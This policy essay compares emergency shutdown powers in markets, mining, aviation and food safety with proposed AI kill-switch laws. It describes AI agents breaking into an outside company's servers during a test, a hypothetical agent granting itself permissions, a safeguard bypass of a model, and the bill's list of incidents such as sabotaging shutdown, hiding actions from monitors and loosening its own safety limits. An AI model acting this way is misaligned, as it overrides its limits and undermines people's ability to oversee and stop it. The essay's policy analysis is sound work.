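Knight already had a legal duty to prevent this. The SEC had adopted its market access rule in 2010 (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 240.15c3–5*, 2011). Under the rule, a broker with direct access to an exchange must set limits in advance on the total exposure of each customer and of the firm itself. Its systems must reject any order that would exceed those limits, as well as orders with an implausible price or size and apparent duplicates. The broker must keep these financial controls under its own control, so customers cannot loosen them. It must also review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

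The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the checks must be automatic if any electronic system helps to carry out a trade. The broker chooses the dollar limit but should be able to justify it. This division of labour is sensible because the firm knows its own business best, the regulator can question its reasoning when there is no emergency, and the software can reject an order in an emergency without human approval. The equivalent of developer review takes place before the emergency.

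The rule's weakness is that firms largely assess their own compliance. Knight's compliance department decided in 2011 that its controls satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, a mistake with test data cost the firm nearly $7.5 million, and Knight corrected little beyond that problem. Its chief executive then signed a certificate saying that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that it did not say Knight complied. Knight paid $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. A regulator that lets AI developers write their own emergency limits would need to test those limits before an accident happens.

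Exchanges now offer a second layer of protection. Under an NYSE proposal published by the SEC, a broker can authorise the exchange in advance to act automatically when the broker breaches a limit. PolicyRisk's *NYSE Arca Adds Safety Nets to Trading Risk Rules* describes a similar arrangement for options trading, in which a firm chooses beforehand whether a breach will trigger a notification, a block on new orders, or a block and the cancellation of most waiting orders. If Knight had had a suitable limit of this kind in place, the NYSE would not have needed to phone the firm repeatedly.

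### Circuit breakers in March 2020

A broker's limits restrain one firm, while a market-wide circuit breaker halts trading for everyone when prices fall too far. American exchanges introduced the first ones in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent in one day the previous October. The current version measures how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7 percent stops trading in shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15. At 20 percent, the market closes for the day. Each of the two shorter halts can happen only once a day, and neither can start at or after 3:25 pm. The rules began as a pilot, which the SEC made permanent in March 2022 (SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval*).

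A computer checks the index every second and alerts the exchanges when the index falls past a threshold, so no official has to decide on the day whether to halt trading. Panic over Covid-19 triggered the 7 percent halt four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. On the 16th, the halt came after one second of trading. The exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities each time, and every stock in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

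The Chicago exchange CME, which trades contracts tied to the index, halted trading manually. Its staff were already on a conference call with the other exchanges and had nothing to decide, but they still took about a minute each time. About 4,400 contracts traded during those delays. A minute is probably close to the fastest that people can manage, and it would be an excellent result for an AI developer.

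It is harder to say whether the halts helped. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm, and research by the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, is similarly favourable. But exchanges run these halts, and the working group consisted of exchanges, the brokers' self-regulatory body and advisers from large financial firms. No one can observe how March 2020 would have gone without the halts. After each of the four, the index fell below the level that had triggered the halt, though its decline never reached 13 percent. The working group also concluded that volatility had fallen to about January's level, but its detailed analysis found this mainly for exchange-traded funds. The volatility of ordinary shares fell only to the level typical of that turbulent spring. In an article by MIT Sloan, the economist Hui Chen asked whether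 it was necessary to pause so often while the market was absorbing a major shock. March 2020 is therefore strong evidence that a pre-agreed halt can be fast and brief, but weaker evidence that it does much good.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced its own circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, rose or fell by 5 percent, trading would stop for 15 minutes. At 7 percent it would stop for the day (BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016*).

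The index fell 7 percent on Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and the market closed early. On Tuesday the regulator defended the rule and said investors needed time to adapt (SHINE's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge*). On Thursday the index fell 5 percent soon after the opening, which triggered a pause. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7 percent within one minute (DW's *China shares trade suspended*). The market had been open for 13 minutes in all (Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days*, 2016). The regulator suspended the rule that night. Its spokesman said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good (Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*).

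One explanation, which economists call the magnet effect, is that investors who expected the market to close rushed to sell while they still could. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market with such a rule and found that prices become much more volatile as they approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Their data supported the model. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the two Chinese halts added to volatility and delayed the market in finding a fair price. But studies of the Chinese data disagree about whether there was a magnet effect, and the MWCB Working Group saw no evidence of one at the 7 and 13 percent thresholds in March 2020.

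The size of the effect may depend on the gap between the thresholds. American exchanges had made a similar mistake in 1997, when their own circuit breaker first tripped.

| Circuit breaker | First pause | Next threshold | What followed the first pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 1997 | 4.5% fall, 30 minutes | About 7%, which closed the market because it was late in the day | Closed after 24 minutes of trading |
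| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% fall, 15 minutes | 7%, closed for the day | Closed after one minute of trading |
| United States, March 2020 | 7% fall, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | Never reached the next threshold |

When only two or three percentage points separate a pause from a closure, investors have good reason to sell as soon as trading resumes. The American exchanges then overcorrected, raising the first threshold to 10 percent in 1998. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt. The exchanges settled on the present thresholds in 2012, after 24 years of adjustment, even though they had precise records of every price. AI regulators should expect to get their first thresholds wrong and should make them easy to change.

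### What an AI developer could copy

Developers and regulators could likewise agree on limits before anything goes wrong. For example, software might end a test if an agent reaches an outside network without permission, or switch off an image feature if it produces more than a set number of sexualised pictures of real people in an hour. Journalists later used AI models to sort Grok's images, so X could probably have counted the sexualised ones as they appeared. The company's lawyers could have reviewed such a limit months before, and it would have switched off photo editing early in the surge, regardless of Elon Musk's views on censorship.

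A program or a named person on duty also has to be able to halt the system before anyone has explained the fault. Knight had no such program or person for its router.

The automatic restart is harder to copy for AI. A mistaken 15-minute trading halt costs investors little, which is a large part of the case for skipping review. Fifteen minutes is rarely enough to find out why a model is misbehaving, so an AI pause would often have to last longer, and a mistaken one would then do more damage.

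The greatest difference between stock markets and AI is in measurement. The S&P 500 is public, and a steep fall in it is close to what a circuit breaker is meant to control. Nobody has a comparable index of how dangerously a model is behaving. A developer can count requests per account, money spent or connections to outside networks, and automatic limits on these would catch many runaway agents. But they would miss a single answer that helps somebody build a weapon, and they would have missed Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, because "fix this code" is an ordinary request from programmers.

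Misusers would adapt to known limits as well. A gang could spread its requests over many accounts to stay below a threshold, or hurry to finish once the service began to slow down. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests that markets can weaken the magnet effect by triggering halts on volatility instead of price. An AI developer could more simply show the exact thresholds to a regulator and keep them from the public. Even with secret thresholds, though, people shut out of one AI model can switch to a competitor's or to weights they have already downloaded, whereas a market-wide halt closes every American stock exchange at once.

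## Emergency orders in mining, aviation and food safety

Most dangers have no measure like the S&P 500 that can trigger a stop automatically, so somebody has to judge when a stop is justified. In American mining, aviation and food safety, a government official often makes that judgment and can act before any court hears the company's side. Congress wrote these emergency powers in quite different ways. Two decisions, the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 and a warning against tomatoes in 2008, give some idea of how officials go wrong when they have to decide quickly.

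### What each law lets an official do

A mine inspector can act fastest. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining*, an inspector who finds an imminent danger determines which part of the mine it affects and orders the operator to clear almost everyone out. A danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can fix it. The inspector must sign a written order describing the danger and the affected area in detail.

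The operator has 30 days to challenge the order before a review commission, which must promptly offer a hearing. Neither the commission nor a court may suspend the order in the meantime. If a danger is not yet imminent and existing technology cannot fix it, officials must investigate and offer a public hearing before they order anyone out.

The miners' representatives can also go to the commission, and they can challenge the lifting of an order as well as the order itself. Nobody had a similar right when OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July 2026, and the people whom the tests might hurt did not know about them.

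The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally has to move more slowly, because before it suspends or revokes a certificate, such as a pilot's licence or a manufacturer's permission to build aircraft, it must give its reasons and let the holder answer. The holder can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, which puts the order on hold. But the U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* lets the FAA declare an emergency, which makes its order effective at once. The holder has 48 hours to dispute the emergency, and the NTSB has five days to rule on that dispute. The NTSB must decide the appeal within 60 days, and its *How to file Emergency Appeals* gives it 30 days to complete the hearing.

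The five-day review is weaker than it sounds. Under the regulation on CustomsMobile, the judge must assume that the FAA's factual claims are true and decide only whether suspending the order would then endanger safety. The judge can admit some evidence, but a pilot who says the FAA got the facts wrong may have to wait for the full hearing. AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"* reports that in the procedure's first six months, none of the 24 airmen who tried it won a suspension. Perhaps all 24 were dangerous, but a review that nobody wins is a weak check on the FAA. Such a review would have helped Anthropic little in June 2026, when the main dispute was about facts.

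Since 2011, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to order a company to stop distributing a food and recall it when there is a reasonable probability that the food is adulterated or misbranded and will cause serious illness or death. Title 21 of the U.S. Code requires the agency to first give the company a chance to do both voluntarily. If the company doesn't, the agency can order it to stop distribution immediately. The agency must then offer a hearing within two days, and can order a recall only after that.

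The FDA's procedure gives the company something like developer review, but the agency can set a deadline for it. The statute doesn't require a deadline, so a hesitant official could let a company stall. Officials also tried making a request of Anthropic before an order on 12 June 2026, but the FDA's rules would have given the company the chance of a hearing by 14 June.

| | Mine inspector | FAA, one certificate | FAA, a whole fleet | FDA |
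|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent danger in a mine | Emergency in which air safety requires immediate action | Emergency related to air safety that requires immediate action | Probable serious illness or death from a food, and a company that has not acted voluntarily |
| Who decides | The inspector | The FAA's head | The FAA's head | The agency can halt distribution; only its commissioner can order a recall |
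| Evidence needed | The inspector's finding, with a detailed written description | An inspection or other investigation, and reasons given to the holder | A finding that an emergency exists | Information from any source that makes the danger reasonably probable |
| Does an appeal suspend the order? | No, and no court may suspend it temporarily | Not in an emergency, unless the NTSB finds that there is none | Not automatically | The statute provides for no suspension |
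| Deadline for review | 30 days to apply, then a prompt hearing with no fixed date | Two days to dispute the emergency, five for a ruling, 60 for the final decision | 60 days to ask a court, with no deadline for its ruling | Hearing within two days |

In each of these emergency procedures, Congress chose not to let a company delay a stop merely by appealing. The sponsors of the proposed AI Kill Switch Act faced the same choice.

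### Four days in March 2019

The FAA used its fleet-wide power on the 737 MAX, then the newest version of Boeing's 737 airliner. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion fell on MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. Boeing began redesigning the software, and the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond, but the planes kept flying.

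On Sunday 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed all 157 people on board.

China grounded its MAX fleet on Monday. The FAA received preliminary flight data the same day, but its staff struggled to compare the raw figures with the more detailed data from Lion Air. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* quotes a government review which found that officials were also receiving information about the plane's configuration that pointed away from MCAS. That evening the FAA told foreign regulators in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) that it had no data from which to draw conclusions.

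By Tuesday Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Malaysia and Singapore had grounded the MAX too. Britain even turned back flights about to enter its airspace (Almond, *Rebuilding U.S. Aviation Leadership*, 2019). EASA's *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019) grounded the plane across the European Union from 19:00 UTC, or 3 pm in Washington, while acknowledging that investigators did not yet know the exact causes.

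On Tuesday, an FAA engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk at more than 13 times the agency's guideline. An official said this suggested a 25 percent chance of an accident within 60 days, according to Shepardson (2023) in *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. The engineer did not finish the analysis and managers did not review it, because they lacked detailed flight data. At 6:10 pm, Daniel Elwell, the acting head of the FAA, said that the agency had found "no systemic performance issues" and had no basis for a grounding. His statement was still on the agency's website two years later (FAA, 2021).

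On Wednesday morning Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, joined an urgent call with Boeing. The House Transportation Committee, which investigated the crashes, published his account of it. Boeing overlaid the data from the two flights and explained the similarities. It also said that a part from the wreckage showed the wing flaps had been up, the only position in which MCAS activates. Bahrami walked into Elwell's office and told him, "we need to ground the fleet."

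President Trump announced the grounding that afternoon (Reints, 2019, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*). The FAA published its own statement at 3 pm, about 85 hours after the crash and a day after the European suspension took effect. The agency had last grounded a new type of aircraft in 2013 (Axios, 2019, *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft*).

The FAA drafted the order better than it timed the decision. *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) let planes already in the air continue to their next planned landing. It also allowed flights without passengers for storage, repairs and testing, so Boeing could work on a solution. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, by contrast, made no exception for the company's own foreign employees. The FAA also addressed its order to the planes' operators, so Boeing had no say in whether they obeyed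 it.

The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion. It would have been much shorter if MCAS had been the only problem, but inspectors and engineers went on to find badly spaced wiring, faults in the flight control computers, and rags and tools in the fuel tanks of undelivered planes.

### Was the FAA too slow?

The Transportation Department's inspector general reviewed the decision in 2023. Wallace reports in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation* that engineers at the FAA office overseeing Boeing had recommended grounding the plane during the investigation because the crashes looked similar, but senior officials chose to wait. The inspector general found that waiting for detailed data was consistent with the FAA's usual process, but called the process outdated. One of his office's seven recommendations, all listed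 by HSToday, was that the FAA document how it decides whether to ground a fleet.

The FAA's hesitation is understandable, since some of the early evidence pointed away from MCAS. But the agency treated the absence of a proven link as a reason to let the planes keep flying, when two crashes within five months in a worldwide fleet of 387 were already strong evidence of a problem. American airlines flew only 74 of those planes. Grounding them on Monday would have cancelled some flights, and the FAA could have lifted the order within days if better data had cleared the plane.

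In the engineer's draft, the chance of an accident was 25 percent over 60 days, which is about one in 200 for each day of waiting. This figure is rough and may cover the worldwide fleet, most of which was soon grounded. But even a fraction of that risk seems too great to justify waiting another day for more certainty. No MAX crashed between Sunday and Wednesday, so nobody died because of the wait, though it damaged the FAA's reputation.

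The delay after the first crash was far worse. The House committee found that after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had projected another 15 fatal crashes over the MAX fleet's lifetime without a fix. Bahrami acknowledged that officials had decided the software changes could wait because they were relying on pilots to cope with a failure. He told the committee he had not known that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation of MCAS and had called the result "catastrophic".

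The FAA's grounding came late, since an earlier one would have saved the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight. The case also shows that a regulator can have every legal power it needs and still be delayed because it relies on a company for information. Boeing had a test result that might have led the FAA to act in the autumn, and in March the FAA acted within hours of Boeing sharing its evidence.

The FAA seems to have been quicker in January 2024, when a panel came off a 737-9 in flight and left a hole in the side of the aircraft. It says it immediately grounded 171 of the planes. That was an easier decision because the damage was obvious.

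### The warning about tomatoes

The first countries to ground the Boeing 737 MAX did so because two crashes looked alike, before anyone had shown a common cause, and they turned out to be right. American health officials were mostly wrong in 2008 when they acted on a statistical link between tomatoes and illness.

On 22 May 2008, New Mexico told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about 19 cases of salmonella infection, according to Food Safety News' *Outbreak team looks back at 08 Salmonella Saintpaul outbreak*. Investigators in New Mexico and Texas asked sick and healthy people what they had eaten. CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Salmonella Saintpaul Infections Linked to Raw Produce* describes a strong association between illness and eating raw tomatoes. Officials warned the public about raw tomatoes on 7 June, 16 days after New Mexico's report.

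People kept falling ill, though at a lower rate. A larger national study then found that sick people were more likely to have eaten raw tomatoes, jalapeño peppers and coriander leaves, often together. Such studies are weak at separating foods that are eaten together. If people eat tomatoes and peppers in the same salsa, contaminated peppers will make tomatoes look dangerous as well. The investigators got a clearer answer by studying groups who had fallen ill after eating at the same restaurants.

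The FDA warned against raw jalapeños on 9 July and lifted its tomato warning on 17 July, according to Growing Produce's *Lessons Learned From 2008 Food Safety Scare*. Investigators eventually found the outbreak strain in peppers from a Texas warehouse and in water and peppers on a Mexican farm. They could not trace the tomatoes to any common source, according to *2008 outbreak of Salmonella Saintpaul infections associated with raw produce*. The Pew Charitable Trusts note that nobody found a contaminated tomato.

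Tomato growers and sellers put their losses at $100 million by the time of the pepper warning, according to Marler Clark's *Warning issued on tainted peppers*. They had an interest in a high figure, but it didn't cover the rest of the tomato warning, which lasted more than another week. Wrongly blaming tomatoes probably also harmed consumers, who went on eating contaminated peppers for a month after the tomato warning. By the end of August, officials had counted 1,463 cases, and two people had died. A wrongful stop can therefore delay the right one, because officials who think they have found the source may look less hard for the real one.

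The officials were not careless, since the early association was strong and tomatoes were an ingredient in the suspect dishes at some of the restaurants. Tomatoes may therefore have caused a few of the illnesses. If peppers had been harmless, people would now criticise the government for taking 16 days. The larger failure was keeping the warning in place for 40 days while tracing found no source.

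The FDA's current recall procedure might not have prevented this. It gives a hearing to a company that receives an order, but the tomato warning was advice to the public about a whole crop. Growers had no order to appeal, and shoppers and restaurants stopped buying anyway. Many of Anthropic's customers reacted similarly to the Pentagon's designation.

### What an AI law could borrow

These statutes sensibly give broader powers to more senior people. An inspector can clear part of one mine, but only the FDA's commissioner can order a recall. An AI law could similarly let a duty officer suspend a few accounts or one dangerous feature for a day, but require the agency's head to sign any order that takes down a whole model.

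Writing down the reasons for an order also takes little time. If a mine inspector can describe a dangerous tunnel in writing before the order goes out, a government department can write a page about a jailbreak. Such a page would have helped Anthropic in June 2026, when it had to respond to evidence it had received only verbally.

Lifting an order should be about as easy as imposing it. Any authorised inspector can lift a mine order once the danger has gone, but the Fable 5 order needed more approvals to lift than to impose. It would also help to set a date by which officials must justify an order again. If the FDA had needed to renew its tomato warning every week, its failure to find a single contaminated tomato might have counted against the warning sooner.

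The best review procedure would combine parts of the existing ones. The FDA offers a hearing within two days, but it hears challenges to its own orders. The NTSB is independent of the FAA, but in its five-day review it mostly assumes the FAA's factual claims are true. An AI developer would need an independent reviewer who can examine the facts within days, while the order stays in force.

These laws rest on experience that AI regulators don't have. Gas and loose roofs have killed miners for centuries, so mine inspectors know how to recognize them. Few officials could look at a model's usage records and tell an attack from ordinary security work, and even OpenAI's staff misread the signs in June 2026. The FAA hesitated to ground the MAX even though it had a numerical guideline for acceptable risk and decades of accident investigations to compare with the new crashes.

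Another reason mining is a poor comparison is that an underground danger has a location, so an inspector can close one tunnel and leave the rest of the mine working. An AI regulator would have to limit an order to a feature, a group of users or a type of request, and would usually need the developer's help to do it.

The salmonella outbreak is probably the closest parallel to many people misusing an unidentified model. Officials would have to trace scattered victims back to a product, and they might suspect the wrong one first. The CDC had investigated many outbreaks before 2008 and still needed more than a month to correct its mistake.

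## The AI Kill Switch Act and California's shutdown plan

Congress has created emergency powers over mines, aircraft and food, but none over AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or stop an AI system. California began planning a similar power that autumn. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

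*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) gives two recent events as reasons for the bill: the Hugging Face intrusion and the stop of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". The bill probably would not have covered either event.

### Which companies the bill covers and what they must be able to do

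Lieu's office published a draft, stamped 13 July, of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The draft's thresholds, deadlines and fines match those in *AI Kill Switch Act*, a summary of the introduced bill by the legislation tracker PRIA.

The bill applies to a company that operates a covered AI system, or a product built on one, and offers that system to others through an API or a hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year afterwards, so these numbers could change. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial services are exempt.

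The company does not need to have built the model. A cloud company that earns enough from selling access to another developer's model would seem to qualify, which would give the Secretary a second company to send an order to. A developer that only publishes its model's weights probably would not qualify, because it doesn't host anything. This omission is sensible, since the developer could not recall the copies.

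Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving a customer's operations to an earlier version, but the final rules could leave these out.

The bill does not require anyone to test the switch regularly. Knight Capital's chief executive signed a certificate about controls that did not work, and an AI company could also believe it can shut a system down until it tries. The Secretary could use the bill's investigative powers to check the switch beforehand, but the bill requires the Secretary to verify compliance only after an emergency order, when a faulty switch may already have allowed harm.

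### Four kinds of incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred outside red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) or other structured testing. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
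- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of a loss of control include a system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, loosens its own safety restrictions or gets unauthorised access to its own weights.

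Only one of the four kinds of incident requires any harm. An agent that hides a single action from a monitor would give the Secretary grounds for an order that same day. The rule that an incident must already have happened may therefore cause little delay with runaway agents, because the first small incident is enough.

The rule matters more when people misuse an obedient model. Suppose a group is using a jailbroken model to plan an attack on a water supply. The model isn't hiding or resisting anything, and nobody has died yet. Officials could argue that this is already a loss of control because the developer did not intend the model to pursue the goal of poisoning a town. The wording allows that reading, but it would make almost every successful jailbreak a covered incident, even a trivial one. If a court rejected that reading, the Secretary might have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million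 in damage.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) correctly states that an order comes after a covered incident, but several other descriptions of the bill omit this limit. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a Politico article on Lieu's website, describes a power to stop models that the government "deems too dangerous". *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), also on his website, describes a power over models that pose an unacceptable risk. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in support of the bill that the government could act on "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The words "credible risk" appear in the bill, but in the clause about what companies must be able to do.

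One clause might give officials a way around this. Companies must be able to suspend accounts that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, which suggests that the Secretary could name accounts before an incident occurs. But a company's lawyers would point out that being able to suspend an account is different from having to do it on request.

The text also does not require the developer's own controls to fail before the government can step in, although according to some summaries it does. That mistake may come from the incidents that involve interference with a shutdown or a monitor, but any one of the four kinds of incident is enough. The Secretary could send an order to a developer that was already handling the problem well, although the order might be hard to defend as proportionate.

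### How the bill would have applied in June and July 2026

Amazon's chief executive warned the White House about Fable 5 on 11 June, after Amazon's researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards in their own tests. The government has not publicly identified any death, large loss or sign that the model was pursuing its own goals. Suspected access to Mythos by a China-linked group is not on the bill's list of covered incidents either. Officials would have had to show that somebody had used the bypass outside a test, and then persuade a court to accept the broad reading of "loss of control". Lieu's office said the bill would deal with models that have "insufficient guardrails", but weak guardrails alone are not a covered incident.

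The bill would add a clearer procedure than the one under export law, but it also leaves export law unchanged. An administration that could not show a covered incident could still send another letter like Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's.

The Hugging Face case is a closer call. OpenAI's agents pursued a goal that OpenAI did not intend, but they did so during a structured hacking test, and one of the two models was a prototype that OpenAI never offered to customers. OpenAI could have argued that these facts put the intrusion outside the bill. The government could have answered that the test did not extend to Hugging Face's servers. The government's reading seems better, since Congress is unlikely to want to exempt an attack on an outside company. Still, Congress could easily make this explicit in the bill now, so that nobody has to argue about it during an emergency.

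### Who decides and how long they may take

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps protect computer networks. Before deciding, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can veto an order. Consultation could catch a factual mistake, particularly if the intelligence agencies know something that CISA does not. It is less likely to stop an order given for a bad motive, because all these officials work for the same president and might share a grudge against a company.

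An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It can require any of the shutdown actions, and the wording leaves room for milder ones. The proportionality requirement improves on Lutnick's letter because a court could ask why the Secretary took down a whole model when suspending 20 accounts would have been enough. The drafters could have gone further, because the clause on emergency orders does not mention disruption to critical infrastructure, which the Secretary must consider when writing the general rules.

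The developer carries out the order, so this is a developer-mediated channel. Unlike Korea's law, the bill has no "good cause" exception, and it gives the developer no legal right to complete its own review first. The developer must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has obeyed, all "as soon as practicable". The bill sets no limit in hours for the stop itself, but the Secretary could presumably write one into the order, since immediacy is part of the test.

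The rules on detection are slower, giving a company 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. If the bill had been in force and OpenAI's staff had recognised what they saw on 27 June as a reportable incident, their report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents broke into Hugging Face. Fifteen days is reasonable for a full account but far too long for a first warning, which could be a phone call.

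### Contesting an order and punishing disobedience

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile, as it does under the mining law. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.

This deadline protects the company less than it seems to, because a busy or hostile Secretary can ignore the petition. Aviation disputes about whether an emergency exists also take five days, but a separate agency decides them. Under the bill, the Secretary reviews their own decision and does not have to give the company written reasons. The Secretary must report to Congress on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

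The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, and the bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary first. The bill sets no deadline for the court and does not forbid it to suspend the order. In the Pentagon case, the same court took 28 days to refuse a pause and 200 days to reach a decision.

A company could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for violating the bill's rules on emergency orders and up to $2 million a day for violating its other rules. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $20 million is about two weeks of revenue from the system. That penalty would worry the largest developers less. The bill has no criminal penalties like those Lutnick threatened.

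Fines also cannot stop a model immediately, because the Secretary can impose them only after reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A faster option is to ask the Attorney General to seek a temporary court order, which the bill allows even before a violation happens.

The most worrying clause exempts technical defects. The bill does not count a violation caused by a defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That makes sense for a faulty reporting form, but read literally, the clause would also excuse a company whose shutdown switch fails during an emergency, as long as the company repairs the switch within that time.

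### A Friday evening under the bill

Suppose the bill has passed and its rules are in force. A developer sells an agent that manages other businesses' computer systems, and one evening the agent begins giving itself permissions that nobody approved. All times are Washington time.

| Date (2027) | Event | What sets the time |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 September, 6 pm | The agent starts loosening its own restrictions at several customers, including an electricity company | Assumption |
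| 7 pm | The electricity company notices, and calls both CISA and the developer | Assumption |
| 11 pm | After consulting the other two officials, the Secretary orders the developer to suspend the agent | Assumption: the bill sets no limit |
| Saturday 18 September, 3 am | The developer finishes suspending the agent and confirms it | Assumption: the bill sets no limit in hours |
| Sunday 19 September, 11 pm | The developer's time to petition the Secretary runs out | 48 hours from the order |
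| Friday 24 September, 11 pm | If the developer petitioned at the last moment, the Secretary's silence becomes a refusal | Five days from the petition |
| Saturday 2 October | The developer's incident report is due | 15 days from learning of the incident |
| Tuesday 16 November | The developer's time to go to the D.C. Circuit runs out | 60 days from the order |
| No date | The court rules | The bill sets no limit |

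The agent runs for nine hours, and all the bill's fixed deadlines fall after the stop. Nine hours may be optimistic, because the Secretary decides in four hours in this scenario, whereas in June 2026 officials took about a day from Amazon's warning to the order. At that pace, the developer would finish suspending the agent at 11 pm on Saturday, after 29 hours.

Now suppose the order was a mistake, because a contractor working for all the affected customers had changed the permissions by hand. The developer finds this in its records on Saturday morning and petitions at 9 am. The Secretary could lift the order by lunchtime, or say nothing until 9 am on Thursday, when the petition would fail automatically. If the developer went to the D.C. Circuit on Monday 20 September and the court moved as it did in the Pentagon case, it would decide whether to pause the order on 18 October and rule on the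 order itself on 7 April 2028. The court could move faster, but the order has no expiry date, so the customers would go without the agent until someone lifted or paused the order.

### What California has asked for

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It required a state agency to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws by 16 November, after consulting the governor's emergency office and national experts. The agency was to assess ideas including a "kill switch" for frontier models, the most advanced ones, and a requirement that companies report more loss-of-control incidents. The order itself gave nobody the power to stop a model. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) notes that Newsom vetoed a tougher bill in 2024. His order revived parts of it.

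At this stage the "kill switch" was something a company would build and control. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), which named four outside advisers on 23 September, described it as an emergency shutoff that companies would have to develop. Newsom's order also raised the idea of an independent organisation continuously verifying that the switch works. This would fill the gap in the Lieu–Moran bill, but not soon, because the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for organisations that want to do such work.

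The recommendations went further when Newsom released them on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). According to Newsroom America's summary of the release, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), the state itself would gain authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It would also check companies' plans for containing risks and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

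| | Lieu–Moran bill | California's recommendations, as summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the stop | The Secretary of Homeland Security | "The state" |
| Required finding | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | An emergency |
| When a court would see it | After a petition to the D.C. Circuit, with no deadline for a ruling | Unspecified |
| How long the order lasts | Unspecified | Unspecified |

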